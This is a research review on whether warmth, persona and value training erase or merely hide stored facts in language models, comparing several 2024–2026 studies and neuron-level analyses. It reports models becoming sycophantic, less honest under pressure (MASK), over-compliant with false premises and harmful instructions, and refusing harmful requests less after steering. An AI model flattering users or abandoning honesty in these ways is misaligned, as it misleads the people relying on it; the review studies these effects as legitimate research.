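Two of the losses in the Wharton results are clearly suppression rather than erasure, and neither suggests that the persona made facts harder to find. A model that answers badly when told to play a toddler is following the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to play an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually citing a lack of expertise.

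### A persona is not a value

The expert and toddler personas describe how much someone knows, whereas a value prompt describes what someone cares about. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), for instance, induces the Schwartz value of power with a prompt that begins, "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", which doesn't imply ignorance of chemistry. The persona studies show that context alone can lower a knowledge score, but we can't infer from them how much a given value would lower it.

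*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found that inducing values in models left their MMLU and GSM8K scores virtually unchanged. TruthfulQA scores varied somewhat, and rose in instruction-tuned models after honesty was induced. These results don't rule out a loss of free recall, which MMLU can miss.

Personality traits lie somewhere between personas and values. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) induced traits such as extraversion in four models of similar size by amplifying some feed-forward neurons and suppressing others, without changing the weights. Averaged across the four models, every trait raised the score for following instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and lowered the score on a test of reasoning. Scores on GPQA, the test of expert knowledge, rose in some models and fell in others. But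 the models scored only 28–30% on GPQA before steering, and guessing would score 25%, so they had little of this knowledge to lose.

Results for open-ended answers are similar. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 questions across 38 expert roles and found only small overall differences in quality. The personas mainly changed the style of the answers and helped most with advice in fields such as medicine and psychology.

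A user's history can have a larger effect than a role. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a simulation in which small models played students and larger ones played teachers. Students of personalized teachers scored 10.5% lower on factual questions than students of ordinary teachers.

### Facts that survive a change of weights

Extending the view to training requires evidence that a model can hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it. Calderon and colleagues, who distinguish between encoded and recalled facts, provide this evidence for models in general. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reason before answering, the share of facts they failed to recall fell from a quarter or more to 11–12%. Across the reasoning models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those it had not encoded. If reasoning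 mostly helped models guess, it should have helped about equally in both cases.

The gap between encoding facts and recalling them is clearest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones it had encoded.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model that stored every fact and had an independent 92% chance of passing each question would be counted as knowing only 0.92⁴, or 72%, of them. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. Calderon and colleagues also report that GPT-5 still missed 17% of the facts it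 had encoded when only the direct questions were counted.

The proportions are different in small models, which most studies of value steering use. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had not encoded 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. For value steering, the useful comparison is between the same model before and after training. If training erased facts, the model would fail both encoding tasks for some facts it had previously encoded. If training only hid them, the model would still pass at least one encoding task for those facts but fail the questions about them.

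Training can also make stored facts easier to retrieve. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts. On a task matching medical codes to their descriptions, DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%. R1 tended to work down the coding system, from chapter to range to procedure. When the prompt told V3 to do the same, its score rose to 71.7% and the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5, so V3 must have stored much of the information it had failed to give.

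Public models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on facts that probably never appeared in its pretraining data, then tested it on unrelated facts that were common in such data but that it had always got wrong. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the tested facts from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same training examples raised it to 0.96%. The model still got most of these facts wrong, but because neither method had taught it the facts, the experiment shows that changing a model's weights can alter its access to knowledge without supplying that knowledge.

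### How fine-tuning can hide many facts at once

The clearest case of training that hides facts comes from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), in which Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a transformer on two sets of fictional biographies, A and B, until it knew them all. They then fine-tuned it only on new people whose details overlapped with B's but not with A's. Recall of A collapsed early in the fine-tuning, then partly returned even though A never reappeared in the training data, and later declined slowly. The model could not have relearned A from the new biographies, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse.

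A simplified model of memory explains the collapse. Each subject's internal representation has a part that it shares with other subjects and a part of its own. If $h_a$ is the model's internal state for an old fact, fine-tuning moves it at a rate of approximately

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

Here α is the share of structure the subjects have in common, and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old facts move together. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the move favours that part.

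Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 5 and the highest-scoring favoured answer scores 2. A shift that adds 4 to every favoured answer raises that 2 to 6, so the model now gets the question wrong. The correct answer still scores higher than the other answers from its own part of the vocabulary, and subtracting the shift makes it the highest-scoring answer overall again.

Transformers also rescale their internal states at every layer, so a large common shift shrinks whatever is specific to each fact. This eventually hinders the new facts too, and further training on them reverses the shift. But smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating and cause the slow erosion that follows. Palit and colleagues confirmed the main part of this account by subtracting the common shift from the trained transformer, which eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model,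 removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

Value training could plausibly cause a shift of this kind, because it trains the model to change every answer in much the same way. A short training run might end while the facts are still hidden. But Palit and colleagues trained their models only on facts, and nobody has yet shown that training on warmth or tradition moves old facts together in this way.

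### Tests that tell erasure from non-use

Researchers can try to recover a missing fact by adding examples to the prompt, having the model reason more, reading its internal activity, or briefly retraining it. Recovering the fact by any of these methods is evidence that it was still stored, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it was lost.

The easiest way to test whether a model still has the facts is to put solved examples in the prompt. These can restore its grasp of the task and the expected form of the answer, which fine-tuning often disturbs. But examples that resemble the question too closely can give the answer away. Examples can also fail to restore accuracy even when the facts are certainly intact. Hu and colleagues put five solved questions before each MMLU question, and adding personas to the prompt still lowered accuracy. Someone who didn't know that only the prompt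 had changed might have concluded that the models had forgotten the facts.

Added reasoning is a stronger aid to recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models that can answer with reasoning on or off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. Reasoning helped even on questions that require no intermediate steps. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the remaining benefit came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning, which led it to the answer.

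Those intermediate facts also weaken the test. When the model invented some of them, its final answer was more likely to be wrong, so reasoning can add errors to a model that already makes things up. Reasoning can also produce a right answer through inference or a lucky guess rather than recall. Models also do not always reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled more facts when the prompt explicitly told them to think step by step.

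Reading a fact from internal activity avoids the need for the model to say it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from a model's internal state whether a proposed answer was correct. They scored knowledge of each question as

$$K=\frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

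For the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", the candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, for a *K* of 0.375, because the model gave a much higher probability to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked all eight correctly. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the models' outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

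A probe only ranks answers that someone supplies, so it tests recognition. It may also detect the model's uncertainty about the wrong answers instead of its knowledge of the right one, although comparing many answers to the same question makes this less likely. The knowledge it finds is also not easy to use. Letting the probe choose among 1,000 of the model's own answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Value steering shifts the model's internal activity, so a probe trained on the original model may fail on the steered one even if the facts are intact.

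Brief retraining produces the largest recoveries. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. A short recovery phase brought it back to nearly 100%, and a recovery phase at the end of the new training still brought back 96%. The early drop was therefore almost entirely a loss of access to knowledge the model still stored.

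Retraining may teach the model the facts again rather than show that they were still stored. Researchers can guard against this by retraining on some old facts and testing on others. With value steering, they also have to check that retraining doesn't undo the value, since a warm model that returns to its original tone may also return to its original accuracy. A convincing test would measure the value again after retraining and show that the facts had returned while the warmth remained.

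## Does the value cause the loss, or the training?

A model trained to be warm has a new tone and has also gone through another round of training. To find out which of these reduces its accuracy, researchers need a control model that gets the same training without the new tone. Ibrahim and colleagues used cold models as their control, but coldness is also a tone, so they could not tell what effect the training conversations alone would have had. Shi and colleagues added the missing control and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They write in their abstract, "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." Distribution shift is a mismatch between a model's training data and the tasks it is tested on.

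Neither team tested a model from 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024, up to the size of GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues trained only models with seven or eight billion parameters, the newest from spring 2025.

### Training on the original replies

Shi and colleagues rebuilt the warmth study's training set from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations, using 15,870 conversations instead of 1,617. They made three versions. The neutral version keeps ChatGPT's original replies. In the warm version, a language model rewrote every reply following Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions. The adaptive version varies the tone with the question: direct for facts and code, firm for corrections, professional for refusals and high-stakes topics such as medicine, and warm for emotional messages.

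They then fine-tuned three models on each version with identical settings: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. They count these as three families, but DeepSeek built its model on a Qwen model, so two of the three come from the Qwen family. The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions each model got right.

| Model | Before training | Neutral replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
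|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |

Neutral training lowered every model's score, by as much as 14 points for DeepSeek. Llama and Qwen3 each scored another 4 points lower when trained on warm replies, but the warm DeepSeek model scored 9 points higher than the neutral one.

A difference of 4 points is 20 questions out of 500, and Shi and colleagues report a single score for each model. If two equally good models each answered their own random set of 500 questions, their scores could differ by about 6 points by chance, and by somewhat less if both answered the same questions. Scores may also vary between runs. The untrained Llama scores 59% on MedQA in the fine-tuning results and 55% in the prompting results, although its other ten scores match. The extra loss from warmth in Llama and Qwen3 could therefore be real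 or noise.

Averaging over more tests makes the comparison steadier. Besides TriviaQA, the suite of 11 benchmarks includes TruthfulQA, MedQA and Medical-o1, a set of medical reasoning problems. Averaged over these four tests and the three models, neutral training lowered scores by 6.7 points and warm training by 6.6. Llama's TruthfulQA score fell 9 points after either kind of training. If Shi and colleagues had compared only the warm models with the originals, as the warmth study did in its main analysis, they would have blamed warmth for a loss that training on neutral replies also caused.

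The results for the adaptive models support the same conclusion. In their training data, responses to factual questions were direct and only responses to emotional messages were warm, yet these models lost an average of 8 points on TriviaQA, slightly more than the uniformly warm models.

Neutral training also made the models colder. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates the empathy of answers to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, Qwen3 scored 3.95 before training, 3.04 after neutral training and 4.00 after warm training. The warm Qwen3 was hardly any warmer than the original but had lost 9 points on TriviaQA, so a change in warmth can't explain much of the loss. But CounselBench has only 100 distinct questions, so it is a rough measure of tone.

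The neutral control has its own weakness because it differs from the warm data in more than tone. The neutral replies are ChatGPT's own words, while the warm ones passed through a second model that may have improved them in other ways. Llama's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 39% to 25% after neutral training but rose to 41% after warm training. It's hard to see why friendliness would help with arithmetic, so the rewriting probably changed something else, such as how clearly the replies set out their steps. That benefit could hide a real loss caused by warmth. A better control would have the second model rewrite every reply without changing its tone.

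The study also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Shi and colleagues measured it by asking models for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user had stated a view. The models already sided with the user 94–96% of the time before warm training, so the training could hardly have raised the rate. The researchers did not repeat the warmth study's test of adding a false belief to a factual question. Their results therefore challenge the claim that warmth makes a model worse at plain questions, but do not test the narrower claim that it makes a model more likely to accept a user's mistake.

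### Warm prompts, with no training at all

If training alone caused the loss, a prompt that asks for warmth should do no harm. Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Four form a scale from a minimal prompt that forbids emotional language to an extreme one that puts emotional connection above everything else. A fifth, called global warmth, copies the instructions from the warmth study. The other three, including one called selective empathy, ask for warmth only where it suits the question. The table shows four of the prompts. Scores are percentages, except for empathy, which is the CounselBench rating.

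| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, empathy | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 73.2 | 3.67 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 43.4 |
| Extreme empathy | 72.0 | 4.73 | 70.2 | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| Global warmth | 62.0 | 4.34 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Selective empathy | 74.6 | 3.35 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 46.0 |

The global warmth prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score by 11.2 points, while the extreme prompt produced more empathy and lowered it by only 1.2. The amount of warmth therefore does not determine the loss, and something specific to the global prompt must matter. That prompt also includes an instruction to write in a relaxed, informal style, like a close friend. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that TriviaQA's exact-match scoring marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently. On MedQA, where the model only has to pick an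 option, the global prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 2.4 points, so much of the TriviaQA drop may come from wording.

The selective empathy prompt avoided the loss and gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts. But trivia questions contain no emotion, so the prompt in effect told the model to answer them plainly. It also made GPT-4o-mini less empathetic than the minimal prompt did, apparently because the model applied "Do not add unnecessary warmth" too broadly. The result is evidence that a model can avoid the accuracy loss from warmth by not being warm, but it leaves open whether one answer can be both warm and accurate.

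Llama's results fit less well with the claim that warmth is not the root cause. The global warmth prompt cut its TruthfulQA score by 16 points and halved its score on Medical-o1, where GPT-4o judges whether the final answer has the right medical meaning, so wording alone should not matter. The prompt changed no weights, so neither forgetting nor a mismatch in training data can be responsible. But the same prompt raised Llama's TriviaQA score slightly and its GSM8K score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt helps a weak model organise its work.

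### Training on data closer to the tests

Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the training conversations. ShareGPT consists largely of long exchanges, while most of their tests consist of a single question. To check this explanation, they built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from ten sources that resemble the tests, and had GPT-4o write warm and adaptive versions of the answers.

Warm training on this set lowered scores far less, by an average of 0.7 points instead of 6.6 across the same four knowledge tests and three models. On TriviaQA, Llama and DeepSeek kept their scores and Qwen3 lost 3 points. Some of this is unsurprising, since the set includes 500 examples from MedQA's training questions and 500 from Medical-o1's. But it contains nothing from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, and scores on those held up too.

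The experiment doesn't isolate distribution shift as the reason. The new set is less than a third the size of the old one, so training took about 150 steps instead of about 500, and shorter training would do less damage with any data. The examples also come from different sources, and GPT-4o wrote all the answers. A more direct test would cut ShareGPT conversations down to single exchanges and train on as many of them as before.

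Warm training on the smaller set also added less warmth than warm training on ShareGPT. On CounselBench, it raised Llama's score by 0.14 and DeepSeek's by 0.09, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 after training on ShareGPT, and it lowered Qwen3's by 0.39. Shi and colleagues trained separate empathy evaluators that mostly ranked the warm version above the original, but the change in tone still looks modest. If a model's tone has barely changed, we have little reason to expect it to lose facts under either explanation.

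The smaller set had no neutral version, which makes its results on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, hard to interpret. After warm training, MASK scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen3. The adaptive models, trained on the same questions, scored between 7 and 29 points higher than the warm ones, so tone clearly made a difference, though to honesty rather than recall. But the adaptive set included examples of firm disagreement, which may have helped those models more than warmth hurt the others. In the ShareGPT results, by contrast, the warm version scored higher on MASK than the neutral one in all three models. MASK can't settle the question because it has only 125 questions and the scores swung so widely.

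Shi and colleagues also used the models from this second experiment to study emotional users. Their benchmark, EMOFACT, takes 1,664 questions and adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each one. In the warmth study, a user's sadness hardly affected the original models but widened the gap between them and the warm ones. On EMOFACT, emotional remarks lowered the original models' scores too. The original Llama lost 4 points on TriviaQA and 14 on Medical-o1, where it sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The warm Llama lost 5 and 4 points respectively. Overall, warm training did not make Llama more sensitive to emotional remarks, although this may again be because the training had made it only slightly warmer.

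In a last experiment, which used reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B generated eight replies to each emotional message, and a second model scored them mainly for empathy. After 500 steps, the CounselBench score had risen from 3.59 to 3.92 and TriviaQA accuracy had fallen from 35% to 29%, while TruthfulQA stayed the same and MedQA rose by 2 points. The second model also rated accuracy, but without reference answers. The loss could therefore come from rewarding empathy or from further training on personal messages. Repeating the run with a reward for something other than empathy, such as vivid description, would separate these two explanations. Shi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it covers one model and one run.

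The body of the paper attributes the ShareGPT losses to "both corpus mismatch and tone choice". This is more careful than the abstract and fits the paper's evidence better.

### Why the cold and neutral controls disagree

The two studies seem to contradict each other. Most of the loss disappeared when Ibrahim and colleagues replaced warm replies with cold ones, but it remained when Shi and colleagues replaced them with neutral ones.

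| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control replies | Warm replies rewritten as cold ones | ChatGPT's original replies |
| Models with a control | Qwen-32b, Llama-70b, GPT-4o | Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate for open models | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Factual questions | Free-text answers, graded by GPT-4o | Mostly exact match or multiple choice |

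A little algebra helps to show what each control can isolate. Let *F* be the rise in errors from fine-tuning on these conversations at all, *W* the further rise from warm wording and *C* the further rise from cold wording, which may be negative. If these effects simply add up, the three kinds of model have

$$E_{\text{warm}}=F+W,\qquad E_{\text{cold}}=F+C,\qquad E_{\text{neutral}}=F$$

more errors than the original. Subtracting the cold result from the warm one gives *W* − *C*, whatever *F* is. The cold control therefore shows that warm wording is worse than cold wording, but not whether warmth does harm or coldness does good. Subtracting the neutral result gives *W* alone, provided the neutral and warm replies differ only in tone.

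For Llama-70b on plain questions, warm training added 4.8 points of error and cold training removed 7.1, so *W* − *C* is 11.9. These results fit the possibility that fine-tuning itself had no effect (*F* = 0), warmth added 4.8 points and coldness removed 7.1. They also fit the possibility that warmth had no effect (*W* = 0), fine-tuning added 4.8 points and coldness removed 11.9. The second possibility agrees with Shi and colleagues' average result, and nothing in the warmth study rules it out for this model.

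This explanation is less plausible for the other two models, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, whose cold versions performed about as well as the originals. If fine-tuning had damaged both models, the benefit of cold wording would have had to cancel the damage almost exactly in each. It's simpler to suppose that fine-tuning itself did them little harm and that warmth caused most of the loss.

Both results can then hold if *F* was small in one study and large in the other. Shi and colleagues trained smaller models on far more conversations at twice the learning rate, and each difference would tend to increase the damage from training itself. Results for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model both teams fine-tuned, offer some support. It made only 0.3 points more errors on plain questions after the lighter warm training, but lost 6 points on TriviaQA and 9 on TruthfulQA after the heavier training.

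The question format may also matter. After the lighter training, this Llama model did lose 8.6 points on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and Shi and colleagues also posed TruthfulQA as a choice between two answers. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports modest drops on MMLU in every model it tested after empathetic fine-tuning. Small models may get worse at picking from a list after almost any training on conversations. But Llama's score on MedQA, also multiple choice in Shi and colleagues' version, fell by only 2 or 3 points, so this can't fully explain the losses.

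Each team could test this account by running the other's control. If neutral training under the original settings did not harm Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, warmth would be responsible for most of their losses. If cold training harmed the three small models as much as neutral training did, tone would matter little for them.

The disagreement is also smaller than the title of Shi and colleagues' paper suggests. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim said, "I don't think the takeaway is 'warmth is bad'", and described the finding as a connection between warmth training and certain failures. That connection could depend on the model, the data and the amount of training.

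### Fifteen values in eight models

Comparing several values, not just warmth, is another way to separate the effect of a value from the effect of the training. If the value causes the loss, accuracy should depend on which value a model learns, whereas if the training causes it, accuracy should fall by about the same amount for every value.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) induced 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception and violence, in eight models from 2024. The models have 8 to 13 billion parameters and include Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 at three stages of development each, and Mistral NeMo at two.

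The researchers took their data from four public collections of answer pairs, in which a person or a model had already marked one answer as better. They used a Mistral model to list the values each answer expressed. To induce honesty, for example, they kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it, and used DPO to train a model to prefer that answer. They did this even when the original rater had preferred the other answer, as in 53% of the empathy pairs, so the training may have rewarded some worse answers.

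Scores hardly changed even so. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* gives most results as averages over the 15 values, and shows the individual values only on a chart for MMLU-Pro. We can still use the spread around the averages to limit how large the effect of any one value could be. On MMLU, the average change was at most 0.01 in every model, with a standard deviation that rounds to 0.00. In a set of 15 numbers, none can lie more than about 3.7 standard deviations from the average. So if these scores are fractions, as their size suggests, no single value can have lowered any model's score by more than about 3 percentage points.

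TruthfulQA scores changed more, and the changes depended more on the model than on the value. The base version of Llama, which had no chat training, lost 5.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 across values. The chat version gained 4.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Given how small these deviations are, the base version must have lost points with most values and the chat version must have gained them. We would expect roughly this pattern if the training, not the value, caused the changes. Honesty may be an exception, since Arora and colleagues single it out for raising TruthfulQA scores in the chat models.

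The training is a weak test of whether all 15 values leave facts intact, because it barely instilled many of them. In the three chat models, training alone raised the share of answers that expressed the target value from about 3% to about 4%. Adding a system prompt that asked for the value raised it to between 21% and 56%.

The values also had very different amounts of training data. The last column of this table gives the average share of answers that expressed the value after both training and prompting.

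| Value | Training pairs | Answers expressing it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 70.6 |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 24.6 |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 14.1 |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 2.2 |
| Justice | 3,590 | 50.4 |
| Violence | 637 | 3.5 |

Each model went through its pairs five times, so training on empathy involved about 330,000 pairs, counting repeats, and training on violence about 3,200. If violence had turned out harmless and empathy harmful, it would have been impossible to tell whether the value or the hundredfold difference in training was the cause. A fair comparison would cut every set to the same size and then check that the values had shifted by similar amounts. Equal sizes alone would not guarantee similar shifts, since the table shows that justice was learned far better than curiosity with less than a quarter of the data.

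The result is informative at least for empathy, which had the most data and the strongest expression, because MMLU scores still held steady. They also held steady in most of the warmth study's models, although Arora and colleagues describe that study as finding a loss on MMLU. They suggest that their own data did less harm because its makers had designed it to improve instruction following and question answering. The warmth study's losses appeared in free-text answers to factual questions, which Arora and colleagues did not test.

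Every value made the models use more empathetic language and validate the user more on AnthroBench, a test of human-like behaviour in chatbots. This complicates the comparison between values. If validating the user more leads a model to accept false claims, all 15 values could cause a similar loss of accuracy, and that loss would look as though it came from the training itself.

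## Do facts and values depend on the same neurons?

Comparing fine-tuned models shows how much their accuracy changes, but not which parts of the model are responsible. If facts and values compete for parameters, they should depend on some of the same parts. Researchers can test this by changing individual neurons, attention heads or directions in the model's activations and measuring the effect on both factual accuracy and value alignment.

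Two results together would show that shared parts of a model cause the trade-off. The first is that changing those parts affects both factual recall and value expression more than changing the same number of random parts does. The second is that training a value while keeping it separate from the facts reduces the loss of factual knowledge. Correlations between neurons and behaviour don't establish either result.

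### Why shared neurons prove little on their own

Researchers usually begin by ranking neurons. For factual recall, a common method uses gradients to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron contributes to the right answer. Papers such as *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) call the highest-scoring neurons knowledge neurons.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that these neurons store facts. The researchers applied the method to a layer of 3,072 neurons, using 20 prompts. Many of the same neurons ranked highest whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Switching off the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that the neurons route information, while the facts arrive through attention. An overlap between these neurons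 and value neurons would therefore not show where the model stores its facts.

Ranking methods can also hide an overlap. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined sparse regression, which looks for a small set of neurons that predicts a behaviour, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. When several neurons fire together, the method keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. If neurons A and B always fire together and both help with facts and values, the method could pick A for facts and B for values, and the two lists would have no neurons in common. This is a realistic worry, because 19 of the 22 neurons that the method picked in Gemma 3 4B correlated above 0.7 with a neuron it had left out.

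Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a behaviour depends on particular neurons:

- how strongly the chosen neurons correlate with others
- whether resampled data yields the same neurons
- whether a different form of regression ranks them similarly
- whether changing them has more effect than changing random neurons in the same layers
- whether the same neurons turn up with other datasets and models

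Their hallucination neurons did poorly on several of these. For example, none of the neurons found with biomedical questions were also found with ordinary web questions.

Some overlap is inevitable. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out that models often store more facts than they have neurons, so some neurons must store several facts. Under superposition, two features can also share neurons without interfering. Only an intervention can show whether this sharing does harm.

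### Safety and helpfulness

The best-known intervention of this kind concerns safety and helpfulness. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations and then used DPO to make them prefer harmless answers. They ran the versions from before and after DPO on the same text and gave each feed-forward neuron a change score:

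$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_{i,t}^{\text{before}}-a_{i,t}^{\text{after}}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the activity of neuron *i* at token *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens. The 20,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 3–6% of each model's total, were labelled "safety neurons".

The researchers tested these neurons by copying their activity from one model into another at every token as the second model wrote an answer. Copying from the DPO model into the earlier version restored over 90% of the DPO model's safety. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced almost the same set of safety neurons.

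Chen and colleagues then repeated the search with models trained to be helpful and found about 15,000 neurons that mattered for both safety and helpfulness. If each set held 20,000 neurons, chance would produce an overlap of only about 1,100 in Llama 2. The rankings for reasoning and information extraction correlated much less with those for safety and helpfulness, which suggests that the overlap does not consist only of neurons that change a lot in any training.

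Finally, they copied the activity of the shared neurons between the safe and the helpful models. An increase in the harmfulness score means the model became less safe.

| Model | Activity copied | Change in harmfulness | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | From helpful to safe model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | From safe to helpful model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | From helpful to safe model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
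| Mistral 7B | From safe to helpful model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | From helpful to safe model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | From safe to helpful model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all six cases, one quality improved and the other got worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require the same neurons to activate differently.

Part of the conflict may come from the test. The researchers scored both safety and helpfulness on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and refusing such a prompt is safe but unhelpful. Any change that made a model refuse more often would therefore raise its safety score and lower its helpfulness score. The conflict was also uneven. In Llama 2, copying the helpful model's activity raised helpfulness by 9.3 points, while copying the safe model's activity lowered helpfulness by only 3.5.

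The helpfulness scores don't measure factual recall, because they came from a reward model, which can give a fluent wrong answer a high score. The study's closest test of knowledge measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text. When the researchers copied safety-neuron activity into the models trained only on conversations, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) stayed at 5.4 in Llama 2 and rose by 0.1 in the other two. Safety neurons may therefore change a model's behavior with little effect on its factual knowledge, although predicting text is an indirect test of that knowledge.

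### Factual errors and compliance

Research on hallucination comes closer to factual recall. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected right and wrong answers to TriviaQA questions and used sparse regression to find neurons whose activity predicted a wrong answer. They needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand to make these predictions. In Mistral 7B, predictions based on these neurons of whether an answer was right or wrong were correct 78.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the same number of random neurons.

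The researchers then scaled the neurons' activity in six models, from zero to three times its normal level. Increasing it generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, rely on misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this tendency over-compliance and argue that hallucination is one form of it.

If they are right, the same few neurons affect both a model's factual accuracy and its tendency to please users. But they measured how their interventions changed compliance, and later tests on factual questions found very little effect. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), switching off such neurons in three models changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

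Cavus and colleagues did find a small, statistically significant effect when they switched off Gemma 3 4B's hallucination neurons. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, which is puzzling because removing a cause of errors should have raised it. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the hallucination neurons.

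The most likely interpretation is that these neurons influence whether a model goes along with a user, and that they tend to be active when its recall fails but don't cause the failure. A value that made these neurons more active could lead a model to endorse more falsehoods without changing the facts it has stored.

### Hallucination and refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads and the refusal of harmful requests. They use "hallucination" only for false statements by a model that has access to the correct facts. In Llama 3 8B, they found a direction in the model's activity that made it hallucinate, then steered the model the opposite way. With the strongest steering, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the model refused harmful requests much less reliably.

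To find the heads responsible, they switched off one at a time and calculated

$$C=I_{\text{wrong}}-I_{\text{right}}$$

where *I* is how far the log-probability of the wrong or right answer falls without the head. If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.8 and the right answer's by 0.2, *C* is 0.6 and the head favours the wrong answer. The researchers scored heads for refusal in a similar way and found what they call a "notable overlap" between the heads behind hallucination and those behind refusal. Intervening on 20 of the shared heads weakened refusal. They did not pair this with a test of factual answers, so the experiment shows that the heads matter for refusal but leaves open whether the same change affects facts.

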